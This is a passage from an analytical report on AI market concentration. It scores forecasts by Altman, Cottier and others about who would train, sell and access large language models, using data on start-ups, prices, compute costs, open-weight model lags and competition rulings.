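Usage data have their own bias. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reconstructs traffic on OpenRouter, a service that resells nearly every developer's API and lets a buyer change models by editing one line. Its volume grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. That is about half the traffic on Google's own API, which comes to about 320 trillion tokens a week at Rijo's figure of nearly 32 billion a minute. People who choose OpenRouter want to be able to switch models, so they probably spread their business across more developers than most buyers do.

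### Start-ups that stopped training

The start-ups that were already building their own large language models when Altman spoke are a fairer test of his scepticism than the famous failures or the famous successes, which would give opposite answers. These nine start-ups are the best known of that group.

| Start-up | Founded | What became of its models |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 2022 | Microsoft hired most of the staff in March 2024 |
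| Adept | 2022 | Amazon hired the leaders and much of the team in June 2024 |
| Character.AI | 2021 | Google hired the founders in August 2024, and the company gave up training large models |
| Aleph Alpha | 2019 | Turned in 2024 from competing on large models to software for businesses and governments |
| AI21 Labs | 2017 | Went on to build smaller models for businesses |
| Cohere | 2019 | Went on to build models for businesses and governments |
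| MiniMax | 2021 | Publishes open-weight models, and listed its shares in January 2026 |
| Zhipu | 2019 | Among the leading open-weight developers, and listed its shares in January 2026 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Sells more than OpenAI |

Four of the nine stopped competing to train large models, all in 2024. The table leaves out small, forgotten start-ups, so the true failure rate was probably higher.

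Inflection had the most money of the four, having raised about $1.5 billion, several times what Mistral had raised when it reached the leading group. Its product, Pi, was a free chatbot with about a million daily users and no obvious way to charge them. Less than two weeks after Inflection released its Inflection-2.5 model, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and most of his colleagues. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to the models, which let Inflection repay its investors.

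Adept was building a model that could use a computer, as Altman had described, but it was training the model itself. When its leaders left for Amazon, the company said that continuing would have required devoting much of its attention to raising money for its models. Character.AI made the kind of companions Altman had in mind when he talked of a model tuned to be "a friend". Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a licence and to rehire two former employees, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Character.AI's interim chief executive then told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become too expensive even for a very well-funded start-up.

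The entry model from the beginning of the report predicts this. None of the four had enough revenue to pay for a frontier training run, and by 2024 their investors could compare them with companies that did.

Their departure strengthened the biggest companies. Shazeer became one of the leaders of Google's Gemini work, and Suleyman took over Microsoft's consumer AI. Google and Microsoft hired the staff and licensed the technology without buying the companies, which is quicker than a merger and often avoids review by competition authorities.

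But start-ups as a group kept competing. xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot all began in 2023, after Altman had predicted that such companies would fade, and reached the leading group within about two and a half years. Investors also backed newer ones. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025 before releasing a product. Some later start-ups failed in the same way as the earlier ones. 01.AI, which the investor Kai-Fu Lee founded in Beijing in 2023, stopped training very large models in early 2025 and built on DeepSeek's instead.

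Staying in the market has also become more expensive since then. Deutscher puts Anthropic's outstanding computing commitments at $895.4 billion at the end of September 2026, and its November share listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A start-up can reach a given standard for much less than that, but Altman's scepticism about start-ups may be more justified in 2026 than it was in 2022.

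### The middle layer

Altman gave copywriting as an example of a good business built on language models. The best-known company doing it was Jasper, which used GPT-3 to write marketing copy and raised $125 million in October 2022 at a valuation of $1.5 billion. Six weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could do much of the same work for free. Jasper laid off staff the following summer.

Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, followed Altman's approach more closely. It worked with OpenAI on a version of its model trained further on American case law. In May 2025 Harvey announced that it would also use Anthropic's and Google's models. By then seven newer models, three of them from companies other than OpenAI, had beaten Harvey's original system on Harvey's own test of legal work. The advantage from tuning had lasted less than a year. Harvey still kept growing, and investors valued it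 at $8 billion in December 2025, evidently for something other than the tuned model, such as its software and its relationships with law firms.

The largest success is Cursor, a program for writing code with AI. Its annualised revenue passed $1 billion in November 2025, and its customers could choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Cursor's problem was its margin. As an invented example, suppose a customer pays $20 a month and uses $16 worth of a supplier's API. The application company keeps $4, or 20%. If it can move three-quarters of the work to a model that costs a tenth as much, its bill falls to $5.20 ($4 + $1.20) and its margin rises to 74%. Actual margins in the middle layer varied widely. In 2025 the venture capital firm Bessemer reported gross margins of about 25% for the fastest-growing AI start-ups and about 60% for steadier ones, against 70–80% for ordinary software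 companies. Anthropic, one of their main suppliers, kept 52% of its revenue after paying for computing in the second quarter of 2026, by Tully's figures, although at the end of 2025 its computing still cost more than its revenue.

Cursor responded by making its own model, Composer, in October 2025. In March 2026 it acknowledged that it had built the second version by further training Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks. Altman had described almost exactly this kind of company, one that adapts another firm's base model for its own customers. But the base model came from a Chinese start-up that had been training its own models, and Cursor did not need OpenAI's permission to use it.

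Depending on a large supplier can be risky. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy Cursor's competitor Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Suppliers also compete with their customers. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do the same job as Cursor, and a company pays only the running cost of its own model, while an outside application pays the API price.

Customers have some power in return. Anthropic depends on five large buyers, and losing one would hurt it. Matt Rogers, who runs the appliance company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating".

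Small tuned models are still scarcer than Altman's forecast implied. Lambert wrote in February 2026 that several companies building agents had asked for cheap, specialised models for repetitive tasks, but that few good ones existed. One obstacle is that only the frontier labs have the best methods for the later stages of training. Customers have also often found it easier to wait for the next general model than to tune the current one.

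### What competition authorities concluded

Competition authorities can demand internal documents, including contracts and sales figures that outsiders have to guess at. In the United States, Federal Trade Commission staff used that power to study Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. They reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had obtained rights to revenue, some say in their partners' decisions and access to sensitive technical and business information. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds. Staff warned that such deals could make it harder for others to get computing power and skilled people, and more expensive for the developers to change suppliers, but they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Andrew Ferguson, who became the commission's chair days later, supported publishing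 the findings but dissented from the section on possible harms.

In September 2025 the American judge Amit Mehta ruled on remedies for Google's illegal monopoly in internet search and treated generative AI as evidence of competition. He gave weight to the threat from chatbots, which had changed the case since it began, and declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. But he barred Google from exclusive contracts for distributing its search engine, Chrome or the Gemini app. Altman had told Hoffman to expect the first "serious challenge to Google" in search. The judge's reasoning supports that forecast, although Xinhua reported that Google's search revenue was still growing by 12% a year in the third quarter of 2026.

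Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. It found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. In July its inquiry into cloud computing concluded that competition was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British spending on rented computing infrastructure, and those two shares alone contributed between 1,800 and 3,200 points to the HHI. In October 2025 the authority placed Google's search business, including its AI-written answers, under a special regime for powerful digital firms, but left out the Gemini assistant for the time being.

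The European Commission opened investigations in November 2025 into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under its rules for digital gatekeepers. In February 2026 it told Meta of its preliminary view that Meta had broken competition law by shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp.

None of these decisions found that one company dominated the market for models. The authorities found or suspected market power in the neighboring markets for cloud computing, search and messaging, where a few companies were already strong before 2022. This fits the revenue figures. An HHI above 3,000 indicates a concentrated market, but the market is hard to call a monopoly when its leader lost its place within a year.

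### Verdicts

Altman's forecast of a small handful of large models was right about sales. Every estimate based on sales gives an HHI above 1,800, and Lambert counts only four substantial suppliers of closed models through APIs. A forecast of no change would also have been right, so Altman deserves little extra credit. His forecast was partly right about frontier training, where three developers lead but about ten are close behind. It was wrong about access, because companies can build on open-weight models from many developers, as Cursor did.

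Altman's forecast that start-ups would stop training their own models was wrong. Four of the nine in the table did stop, so his scepticism was reasonable for a typical start-up. But he applied it to all of them, and one of them now has more revenue than OpenAI. A 2022 forecast that start-ups would keep training models would have been more accurate.

Altman's forecast that companies adapting others' models would create a lot of value was partly right. Cursor and Harvey did create a lot of value, but the evidence is weaker for his claims that it would be "enduring" and would come from special versions of models that improved with use. Harvey's tuned system fell behind general models in less than a year, and the companies whose models Cursor and Harvey rely on now sell competing products.

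## Ben Cottier's forecasts of how models spread, 2022

Over the same summer, Ben Cottier, a fellow at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, was studying how other developers had caught up with Altman's lab, the leader at the time. He made case studies of nine language models, including GPT-3, spent about 500 hours on the project and consulted about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models and 13 on AI governance. Rethink Priorities published his findings as *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* in December 2022. Unlike Webb, Hoagy or Altman, Cottier put probabilities on some of his forecasts.

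Cottier expected new models to spread slowly, and he wanted them to, because he thought advanced AI would be safer with fewer leading developers. He acknowledged that many of his estimates had ranges spanning a factor of ten and that his sample was small, with nine models from one field. He had only low to medium confidence in his predictions.

### How GPT-3 spread

DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. It did not publish the result for another year, so outsiders learned of Gopher 19 months after the GPT-3 announcement.

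Meta's OPT-175B, the model that prompted Dickson's essay, appeared 23 months after GPT-3 and was the first equally good model with downloadable weights. It scored about 2% worse than GPT-3 on average over 14 tests, just within the margin Cottier allowed. Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get Meta's approval to download it. Anyone could download BLOOM, which followed in July 2022. Cottier thought GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University and Zhipu announced in August, was probably better than GPT-3, but users needed approval to download it.

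Cottier was 90% confident that on 15 November 2022 nobody could immediately download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. He was also 85% confident that the only developers of such models by then were AI companies with more than $10 million, some of them working with universities or governments. This report does not score these statements because they describe 2022.

The main obstacles to copying GPT-3 were computing power and skilled people. Cottier estimated that computing made up 87% of the combined cost of computing and salaries, while collecting GPT-3's training text cost only about $660,000. With a computing budget of $2 million, only the top three to seven labs could have copied the model, because they wasted less and had their own machines. With $10 million, a developer could afford mistakes and would need only about four people with two years of relevant experience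 between them.

Google and DeepMind already had the machines and the people to build a model like GPT-3, but according to Rethink Priorities, they didn't know how useful it would be. Publicity about GPT-3 therefore did more than anything else to speed up the spread of such models, followed by sponsored computing and free software for training large models. Meta, AI21 Labs and EleutherAI, for example, used Nvidia's Megatron-LM code.

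### Why the copy was cheaper

Cottier estimated that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, a sevenfold fall in two years. The GPT-3 figure is less certain, with a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million. Pilz and colleagues cite a rental estimate of at least $4.6 million, just below that range. Including experiments and failed attempts, computing cost about $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B.

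Better chips explain much of the difference. Meta used Nvidia's A100, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI used. If Meta got the full sixfold gain, free software and published know-how would account for only the remaining factor of about 1.2 (7 ÷ 6), or more if the gain was smaller.

In March 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier estimated that following these laws would also cut the cost of matching GPT-3 roughly threefold.

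### What Cottier forecast

Cottier made four forecasts that can be scored:

- Models of GPT-3's ability would spread faster than they had so far.
- New leading models would spread less easily than GPT-3 had.
- The top three developers would publish less about their language models than in the previous three years (70%).
- Google would publish fewer of its best language models (65%).

Cottier based the first forecast on cheaper chips, more efficient algorithms, better free tools, and the many developers who would have ordinary reasons to publish what they made.

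In 2022, Ben Cottier expected leading labs to reveal less as their models became more valuable, so followers would have to do more of the research themselves. He also expected computing costs to remain the main obstacle. He expected the leaders to stay more than two years ahead of "other actors" in their ability to produce the best model of the day, but he did not say which developers belonged in each group. He thought it more likely than not that after five years, either the leaders would be too far ahead for anyone to copy them or even developers who believed in openness would decide that publishing was too risky.

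However, Cottier also gave a 70% chance that for the next five years at least one developer would stay no more than a year behind the best models and deliberately spread its capabilities. That forecast runs to the end of 2027, so it is too early to score, but it has held so far because of Meta and then several Chinese labs.

### The price of a given ability

The first forecast started to come true within three months. Meta announced Llama in February 2023, and its 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most of the tests in Meta's paper. After the model's weights leaked, anyone with a good graphics card could run it.

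Prices also fell. OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in 2020, according to Du. In February 2025 Google charged $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much better model, so the price fell 600-fold in under five years, or about fourfold a year. Gemini 2.0 Flash also does better on most tests than the original GPT-4, which cost $30 in March 2023, so the price of GPT-4's level of ability fell 300-fold in 23 months.

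Prices per token can mislead, because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore worked out what it cost to run a whole benchmark. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price on the market at the time, which they took from archived web pages. They then estimated

log(price) = a + b × score + c × time,

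where c measures how fast the price falls when the score stays the same. (They first transformed the scores so that gains near 100% counted for more.) They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. From April 2024 to November 2025, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. When they included every model, it fell about half as fast.

Prices fell fastest for the newest abilities. On the science test GPQA, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. This suggests Cottier's forecast for GPT-3's level was, if anything, too narrow, because abilities well above GPT-3's also became cheap quickly.

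### Chips, algorithms and competition

Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes by looking at open-weight models. Any cloud company can host such a model, so nobody can charge much more than it costs to run, and a fall in its price should mostly reflect better technology. They divided that fall by the improvement in chips, about 1.3-fold a year, and attributed the remainder to algorithms. They then attributed the difference between the price falls for closed and open models to competition. On GPQA, if the total fall were sevenfold a year, the calculation would be

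7 ≈ 1.3 (chips) × 3.2 (algorithms) × 1.7 (competition).

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms would account for about 60% of the fall, competition for just over a quarter and chips for the rest. These proportions are uncertain, since *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8 for the factor of 3.2.

"Algorithms" here includes distillation, better training data and designs that use only part of the model at a time. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, which cuts the computing about 18-fold. Much of the gain from algorithms therefore comes from using smaller models, or only part of a larger one.

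Du attributes essentially all of the fall in prices to software and design, and a slightly negative share to chips. That is hard to believe, given how much the A100 helped Meta. Du's method attributes to technology whatever the measured inputs do not explain, so it probably counts lower profit margins as technology too.

Competition clearly affected prices in some cases. In May 2024 OpenAI introduced GPT-4o at $5 per million tokens, a sixth of GPT-4's original price, and DeepSeek offered V2 at $0.14. OpenAI followed in July with GPT-4o mini at $0.15. The following January, DeepSeek priced its reasoning model R1 at $0.55, against $15 for OpenAI's o1. Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power. The price gap is good evidence that o1 had a large margin, but it does not show how large, because the two models may have cost different amounts to run and DeepSeek may have sold R1 at a loss.

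### The cost of training to a fixed standard

The cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability has also fallen, even as the largest runs have become more expensive. GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million in hardware depreciation and energy. DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model released 21 months later, cost $5.4 million to train by Du's figures, a fall of about threefold a year. The two totals cover slightly different expenses, and both leave out research and failed experiments.

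Broader estimates also show a fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, combined about 40 benchmarks into one scale of ability and compared it with the compute used to train each model. They concluded that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same level. An older estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction each year. Its 95% interval, about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year, includes the newer figure.

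Copying GPT-3 in December 2026 probably costs between about $18,000 and $570,000. The lower figure assumes that better methods alone have cut OPT-175B's $1.7 million cost 2.7-fold a year. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the progress it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the transformer, and most of the rest to the Chinchilla laws. GPT-3 was already a transformer, so anyone copying it could gain only from the Chinchilla laws. Cottier's threefold saving would leave a cost of about $570,000, not far from what Mosaic was offering in 2022.

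The same paper reports that better algorithms did not help everyone equally, because the important innovations worked best at large scale. An earlier estimate put the efficiency gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, but for very small training runs (about 10¹⁶ FLOP) the gain may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold expected from better chips. Developers with a few million dollars still benefited a great deal, but a student with one graphics card gained much less from training a model than from downloading one.

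### Models that run at home

In 2022, running a model of GPT-3's size meant renting a machine with several expensive processors. Rethink Priorities estimated that running BLOOM for a day would cost $240 and produce 150 million words, while the same number of words would cost $4,000 through OpenAI's API. But setting up BLOOM would take a top computer science graduate about three months. Cottier thought that hundreds to thousands of people had the money and skill to run it.

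According to Epoch AI, by August 2025 anyone with a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI's data can also be used to time when open models matched particular closed ones. The scores below are percentages on GPQA, and each open model is the first on Epoch AI's list to reach the closed model's score.

| Closed model | Score | First match on one gaming card | Score | Months later |
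|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 31 | Phi 3 Medium, April 2024 | 33 | 10.3 |
| GPT-4 Preview, November 2023 | 42 | Qwen2.5 32B, September 2024 | 47 | 10.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 47 | Qwen2.5 32B, September 2024 | 47 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 49 | QwQ-32B-Preview, November 2024 | 56 | 6.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 54 | QwQ-32B-Preview, November 2024 | 56 | 5.3 |
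| o1-mini, September 2024 | 62 | DeepSeek-R1 32B student, January 2025 | 62 | 4.3 |
| o1, December 2024 | 75 | None by August 2025 (best score 74) | – | More than 8 |

Better chips explain little of this. A top gaming card had 24 gigabytes of memory in 2020 and 32 in 2025, while GPT-3's parameters would take up about 350 gigabytes. Instead, developers fit more ability into models of roughly 30 billion parameters. Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 36% in June 2024, and LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% thirteen months later.

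Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. In its data, for example, Tencent's Hunyuan-4B scored 61% on GPQA in August 2025, slightly above the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 52%, compared with Claude's 77%.

Hardware requirements have kept falling since then. In a 2026 talk published by the conference organiser AI Engineer, a speaker recalled that the first local model able to work inside a coding agent had needed at least four gaming cards a year earlier, and said that a better model now needed only one. Tunguz reported in 2026 that Google's free Gemma 4 E4B ran on a phone and matched GPT-4o, 23 months after GPT-4o came out. That comparison uses HumanEval, a test of short programming exercises, and does not show that the phone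 model is as good at anything else.

### Cheaper tokens, dearer tasks

The best AI is still not cheap to use, despite falling prices. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models got bigger and wrote more before answering. For example, if the price per token fell tenfold but a new model used 30 times as many tokens, each task would cost three times as much.

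Some of the progress at the frontier came from this extra spending. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant, GPQA scores improved only about half as fast. At the extreme, OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

People with little money can do more with AI models every year without getting any closer to what the richest customers can do. That gap does not count against Cottier's first forecast, which concerns a fixed level of capability.

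### The labs' growing secrecy

In all nine of Cottier's cases, the developers had published their model's design, training process and settings. Three months after his study came out, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that gave none of these details. OpenAI also withheld the model's size, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. Cottier had listed both, along with avoiding regulation, among the reasons he expected labs to become more closed.

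Other leading labs did much the same. Of the 25 entries for closed models in Epoch AI's data on consumer hardware, only GPT-4's gives a parameter count, which OpenAI has never confirmed. Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023), in *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, studied about 17,000 papers and found that companies' share fell in 2023, mainly because Google and other large firms published less. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some of its papers on generative AI for six months. OpenAI became more open by publishing gpt-oss, but it still does not describe how it trains its best models. Cottier's 70% forecast has come true so far, both for the three labs he named (Google, DeepMind and OpenAI) and for today's top three.

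Whether the Google forecast came true depends on what Cottier meant by "today". In 2019 Google published the weights of T5, which was then among the best language models. By 2022 it was keeping its best ones, LaMDA and PaLM, to itself, so if "today" meant the end of 2022, it could not have published fewer. But Cottier called Google's record in recent years mixed, so he probably meant a longer period. By that standard the forecast came true. Google has never published the weights of a Gemini model, and its open Gemma models are much weaker. In March 2025 Gemma 3 27B scored 43% on GPQA and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84%.

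### Why secrecy did not stop the spread

Cottier was right that the leaders would become more secretive but wrong about how this would affect the spread of models. Open-weight models took 23 months to match GPT-3, and Epoch AI estimates that their average lag in early 2026 was four months. Even on the tests least favourable to open-weight models, the lag was well below two years.

Cottier's own estimates suggest why secrecy had so little effect. He calculated that knowing GPT-3's training settings saved a follower about 8% of the computing bill, and that publishing the training code would have saved EleutherAI about two months and Meta about two weeks. These savings are small for a well-funded developer, so withholding the information could not delay one for long. Meta and Google could also rediscover most of it, and others published what they found, including DeepSeek, which described in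 detail how it trained V3 and R1.

The most valuable information was that the method worked, as EleutherAI had argued about GPT-3, and no company can hide that while selling the product. Rivals could also learn from the product's outputs by distillation, but Cottier's study does not discuss distillation as a way for models to spread. He did expect the incentive to steal models to grow.

The remaining obstacle was the cost of computing, and Cottier underestimated how many firms would raise the money for it. The compute needed for a given ability fell so fast that a developer spending far less than the leaders could get close to them a few months later. The falling costs he relied on in his first forecast therefore undermined his second.

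### Scoring the two probabilities

If both forecasts came true, the Brier scores are

(0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 for the top three labs, and (0.65 − 1)² ≈ 0.12 for Google.

Cottier's average score is 0.11, much better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. It is also better than he should have expected, since he would average about 0.22 over many similar forecasts if his probabilities were exactly right.

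Two forecasts are weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, and the result here also depends on the reading of one ambiguous word. If the Google forecast counts as wrong because of the 2022 baseline, it scores 0.42, and the average rises to 0.26, slightly worse than guessing. The same commercial pressures make Google and its rivals more secretive, so the two forecasts amount to little more than one test. Two independent forecasts with a 50% chance each would both come true a quarter of the time, but this would rise to half the time if they always had the same outcome.

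A reliable judgement would take many more questions. A forecaster whose 70% forecasts are well calibrated scores, on average, only 0.04 better than one who always says 50%. Individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the average of n independent scores has a standard error of 0.18/√n. The advantage reaches two standard errors only at about 84 questions.

### Verdicts

Cottier forecast that models of GPT-3's ability would spread faster, and access to them did. Within months, such models went from being available on request to running on ordinary computers, and far better ones followed. A forecast of no change would have been badly wrong, but anyone who extended the fall in costs from 2020 to 2022 would also have expected access to spread faster.

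Cottier's forecast that new leading models would spread less easily failed. The lag shrank instead of growing, so a forecast of no change would have been closer. Some of his reasoning was sound, since the leading developers did become more secretive and no outsider has the weights of their best models. But his definition of diffusion includes developing a comparable model independently, and many developers have done that.

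Cottier correctly forecast that the top three labs would publish less. The forecast deserves some credit, because predicting no change would have been wrong, but OpenAI and Google had already started to withhold their models by then.

The forecast about Google held if the comparison is with the years before 2022. But it deserves less credit because Google had already stopped publishing its best models and only had to continue doing so.

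## The scores compared, and forecasts made since

The table below lists the verdicts on the seven cases by kind of concentration. "Spread" marks forecasts that expected more developers or wider access, so "held" in those cells means that control became less concentrated. A dash means that the forecast did not address that kind of concentration.

| Case | Frontier training | Access | Sales | Inputs |
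|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb, 2019 | Failed for the named firms, held for their number | – | – | Held in part |
| The compute divide, 2019–2022 | Held in part; Ganguli and colleagues' forecast held (spread) | – | – | Held for chips, in part for data centres |
| Hoagy, 2020 | Held in part for a handful of players, failed for a growing lead | Failed | Held | – |
| Stanford, 2021, and Dickson, 2022 | – | Stanford's failed in months and held in part by ability; Dickson's failed | Held in part | Held in part |
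| Many developers, 2021–2023 | Held in part (spread) | Held (spread) | – | – |
| Altman, 2022 | Held in part for a small handful, failed for start-ups | Failed | Held | – |
| Cottier, 2022 | Failed | Held (spread) | – | – |

The verdicts depend more on the kind of concentration than on the forecaster. Every forecast that a few firms would control access failed, at least when measured by the lag, while the forecasts of wider access were correct. No forecast about sales or inputs failed outright. Most verdicts on frontier training are mixed, because three developers lead and about ten are close behind. Altman's remark about a small handful of models was right about sales but wrong about access.

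Most of the correct forecasts about sales and inputs got little credit, because a forecast of "no change" would have done as well. Nearly all the forecasts that beat "no change" were for more developers or wider access. The exception is Cottier's forecast that the top labs would publish less, which does not fit any of the four columns.

### If "capable" means the best model of the day

The access column uses a fixed level of capability, such as GPT-3's. Its verdicts would be very different if "capable" meant the current frontier. On 3 December 2026, by Raschka's figures, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 points, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337. Three companies made the strongest closed models. By that standard, Hoagy, Dickson and Altman were right about access, and the forecast that there would be many developers was only partly right. The verdict on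 Cottier's forecast of faster spread would stay the same, because his forecast was about GPT-3's level.

On this reading, a forecast of concentration is very hard to get wrong. One company usually has the best model, so the forecast fails only if an open-weight model matches it, as arguably happened for a few weeks in the summer of 2024.

It is fairer to score the forecasts with a tolerance, counting a model as capable if it matches what the best closed model could do t months earlier. A few firms then control access only if t is shorter than the time by which open models lag closed ones. That lag is about three months on the Progress Index and eight to ten months on the private tests in *How far behind are open models?* Someone who needs this month's best model therefore has only a few suppliers, while someone content with last year's best can download an open model that matches it. Mozilla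 found a similar pattern on 1 September 2026, when closed models held the top four places on a leading index and open models held the next four.

### If the check had come earlier

The date of the check matters as much as the standard.

| Claim | December 2023 | February 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five or fewer developers can train a model close to the best | Held | Held in part | Held in part |
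| A few firms control access at GPT-3's level | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| A few firms control access at GPT-4's level | Held | Failed | Failed |
| A few suppliers take most of the sales | Held | Held | Held |
| A few firms supply most of the chips | Held | Held | Held |

At the end of 2023, GPT-4 was nine months old and no open-weight model had matched it. Cloutier and colleagues averaged tests for that period, scaled so that the best result was 100. The open-weight Llama 2 70B scored 39.9, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was not OpenAI's best model, scored 75.7. By December 2024, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 had 94.1 and GPT-4o had 95.5.

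A reviewer in December 2023 would therefore have judged the Stanford forecast of a lasting gap correct and Ng's forecast of many suppliers wrong about cutting-edge models. In February 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1, the lag was close to its smallest, and a reviewer would have concluded nearly the opposite.

At the end of 2023, Altman's doubts about start-ups looked wrong, because the nine that were training their own models when he spoke were all still competing. By early 2025 four had stopped, and his doubts looked perceptive. By late 2026 one of the other five, Anthropic, was selling more than OpenAI.

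### Which mistakes explain the errors

With only seven cases, some explanation is likely to fit by luck. A good explanation should separate the forecasts that failed from those that came true.

By that standard, the best explanation for the errors about access is that forecasters overlooked firms that benefit from giving models away. Hoagy and Altman did not discuss such firms. The Stanford authors counted on volunteers and small groups to supply open models, and Dickson treated Meta's release of OPT as too limited to matter. Ng and Cottier, who were right about access, expected developers to keep publishing.

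Some of the motives for publishing weights were hard to foresee. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines. In the inequality C > S, a shortage of chips limits S, the profit from selling access, because the developer cannot serve everyone who wants to pay. So even a developer with a very strong model can have a reason to publish it.

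Confusing the frontier with a fixed level of capability explains less. Hoagy and Dickson used the size of the best models to predict who would be able to use capable models in general. Ng made the reverse mistake, since his title is about the cutting edge but his argument about yesterday's supercomputers fits a fixed level better. Cottier distinguished the two and still got the frontier wrong.

Webb's list and the expectation that only the big technology companies would train frontier models both came from assuming that the current leaders would stay ahead. That assumption is still risky. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described OpenAI as playing catch-up with Anthropic despite its early lead. In July, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* ranked Google seventh among developers by the strength of their best models, behind Moonshot, Zhipu and Meta. Four months later Google released Gemini 4 and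 was back in the top three. The assumption worked much better for chips and cloud computing, where Nvidia, TSMC and the large cloud companies kept their positions, because chip factories and data centres take years to build, while a rival can train a model in months.

### Why rising costs did not widen the gap

Many of the forecasters extrapolated the cost of training but not the revenue that would pay for it. A market can support at most M/F suppliers, where M is the total margin in the market and F is the cost of training. The generative AI market was worth about $3 billion in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic alone took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $108 billion a year, 36 times as much. The record cost of a single training run rose only about tenfold between GPT-4 and mid-2026. If margins had grown in line with revenue, there would now be room for more suppliers than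 in 2023.

That calculation favors new entrants because it uses revenue rather than margin, and because the leading labs' research budgets have grown faster than the cost of their largest runs. But it shows why a rising F alone is weak evidence of how many firms will survive.

Costs also mislead about the lag. Suppose that the leader has k times as much training compute as a follower, that copying the leader's methods and outputs cuts the compute the follower needs by a factor d, and that better methods cut it by a further factor g each year. The follower can match the leader's model after

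L = log(k/d) / log(g) years.

If k = 10, d = 5 and g = 6, the yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, then L is log 2 / log 6, or 0.39 years (4.6 months). If both developers spend ten times as much, k and the lag stay the same. If only the leader doubles its spending, k rises to 20 and the lag doubles to 9.3 months.

The value of d is a guess, and the model ignores differences in skill. Still, it shows that a forecaster needs to know whether the leaders' spending will grow faster than the followers', which can't be inferred from rising costs alone.

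This is probably why Cottier's second forecast failed. He separated the frontier from a fixed level, allowed for firms that publish, and gave probabilities for some of his other forecasts, but he expected the cost of computing to keep followers more than two years behind. Lambert later made a similar mistake. In *Open models recap* (July 2026), he said he had expected the gap between closed and open models to grow because training takes so much capital, but that it seemed to be shrinking. One reason he gave was that Chinese labs were trying to catch up, which is cheaper than pushing the frontier. In the formula, that means a larger d.

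Leaving out a date or a measure made a forecast's errors harder to see, though it did not make any forecast wrong. This is why the Stanford forecast got different verdicts under different measures. Lambert and his co-host, Florian Brand, had predicted for 2026 that the gap would stay within a few months. In the same conversation, Brand joked that they were safe because they had not said whether that meant three, six or nine.

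### Natural monopoly at the frontier, 2023

A natural monopoly is a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several can. When Vipra and Korinek argued in September 2023 that the most capable models tend towards one, they gave several reasons besides the high fixed cost of training:

- One general model can serve many industries, so a firm that already has one can enter a new market cheaply.
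- Skilled researchers and advanced chips are scarce, and the leaders already have them.
- Developers had begun to keep their methods secret.

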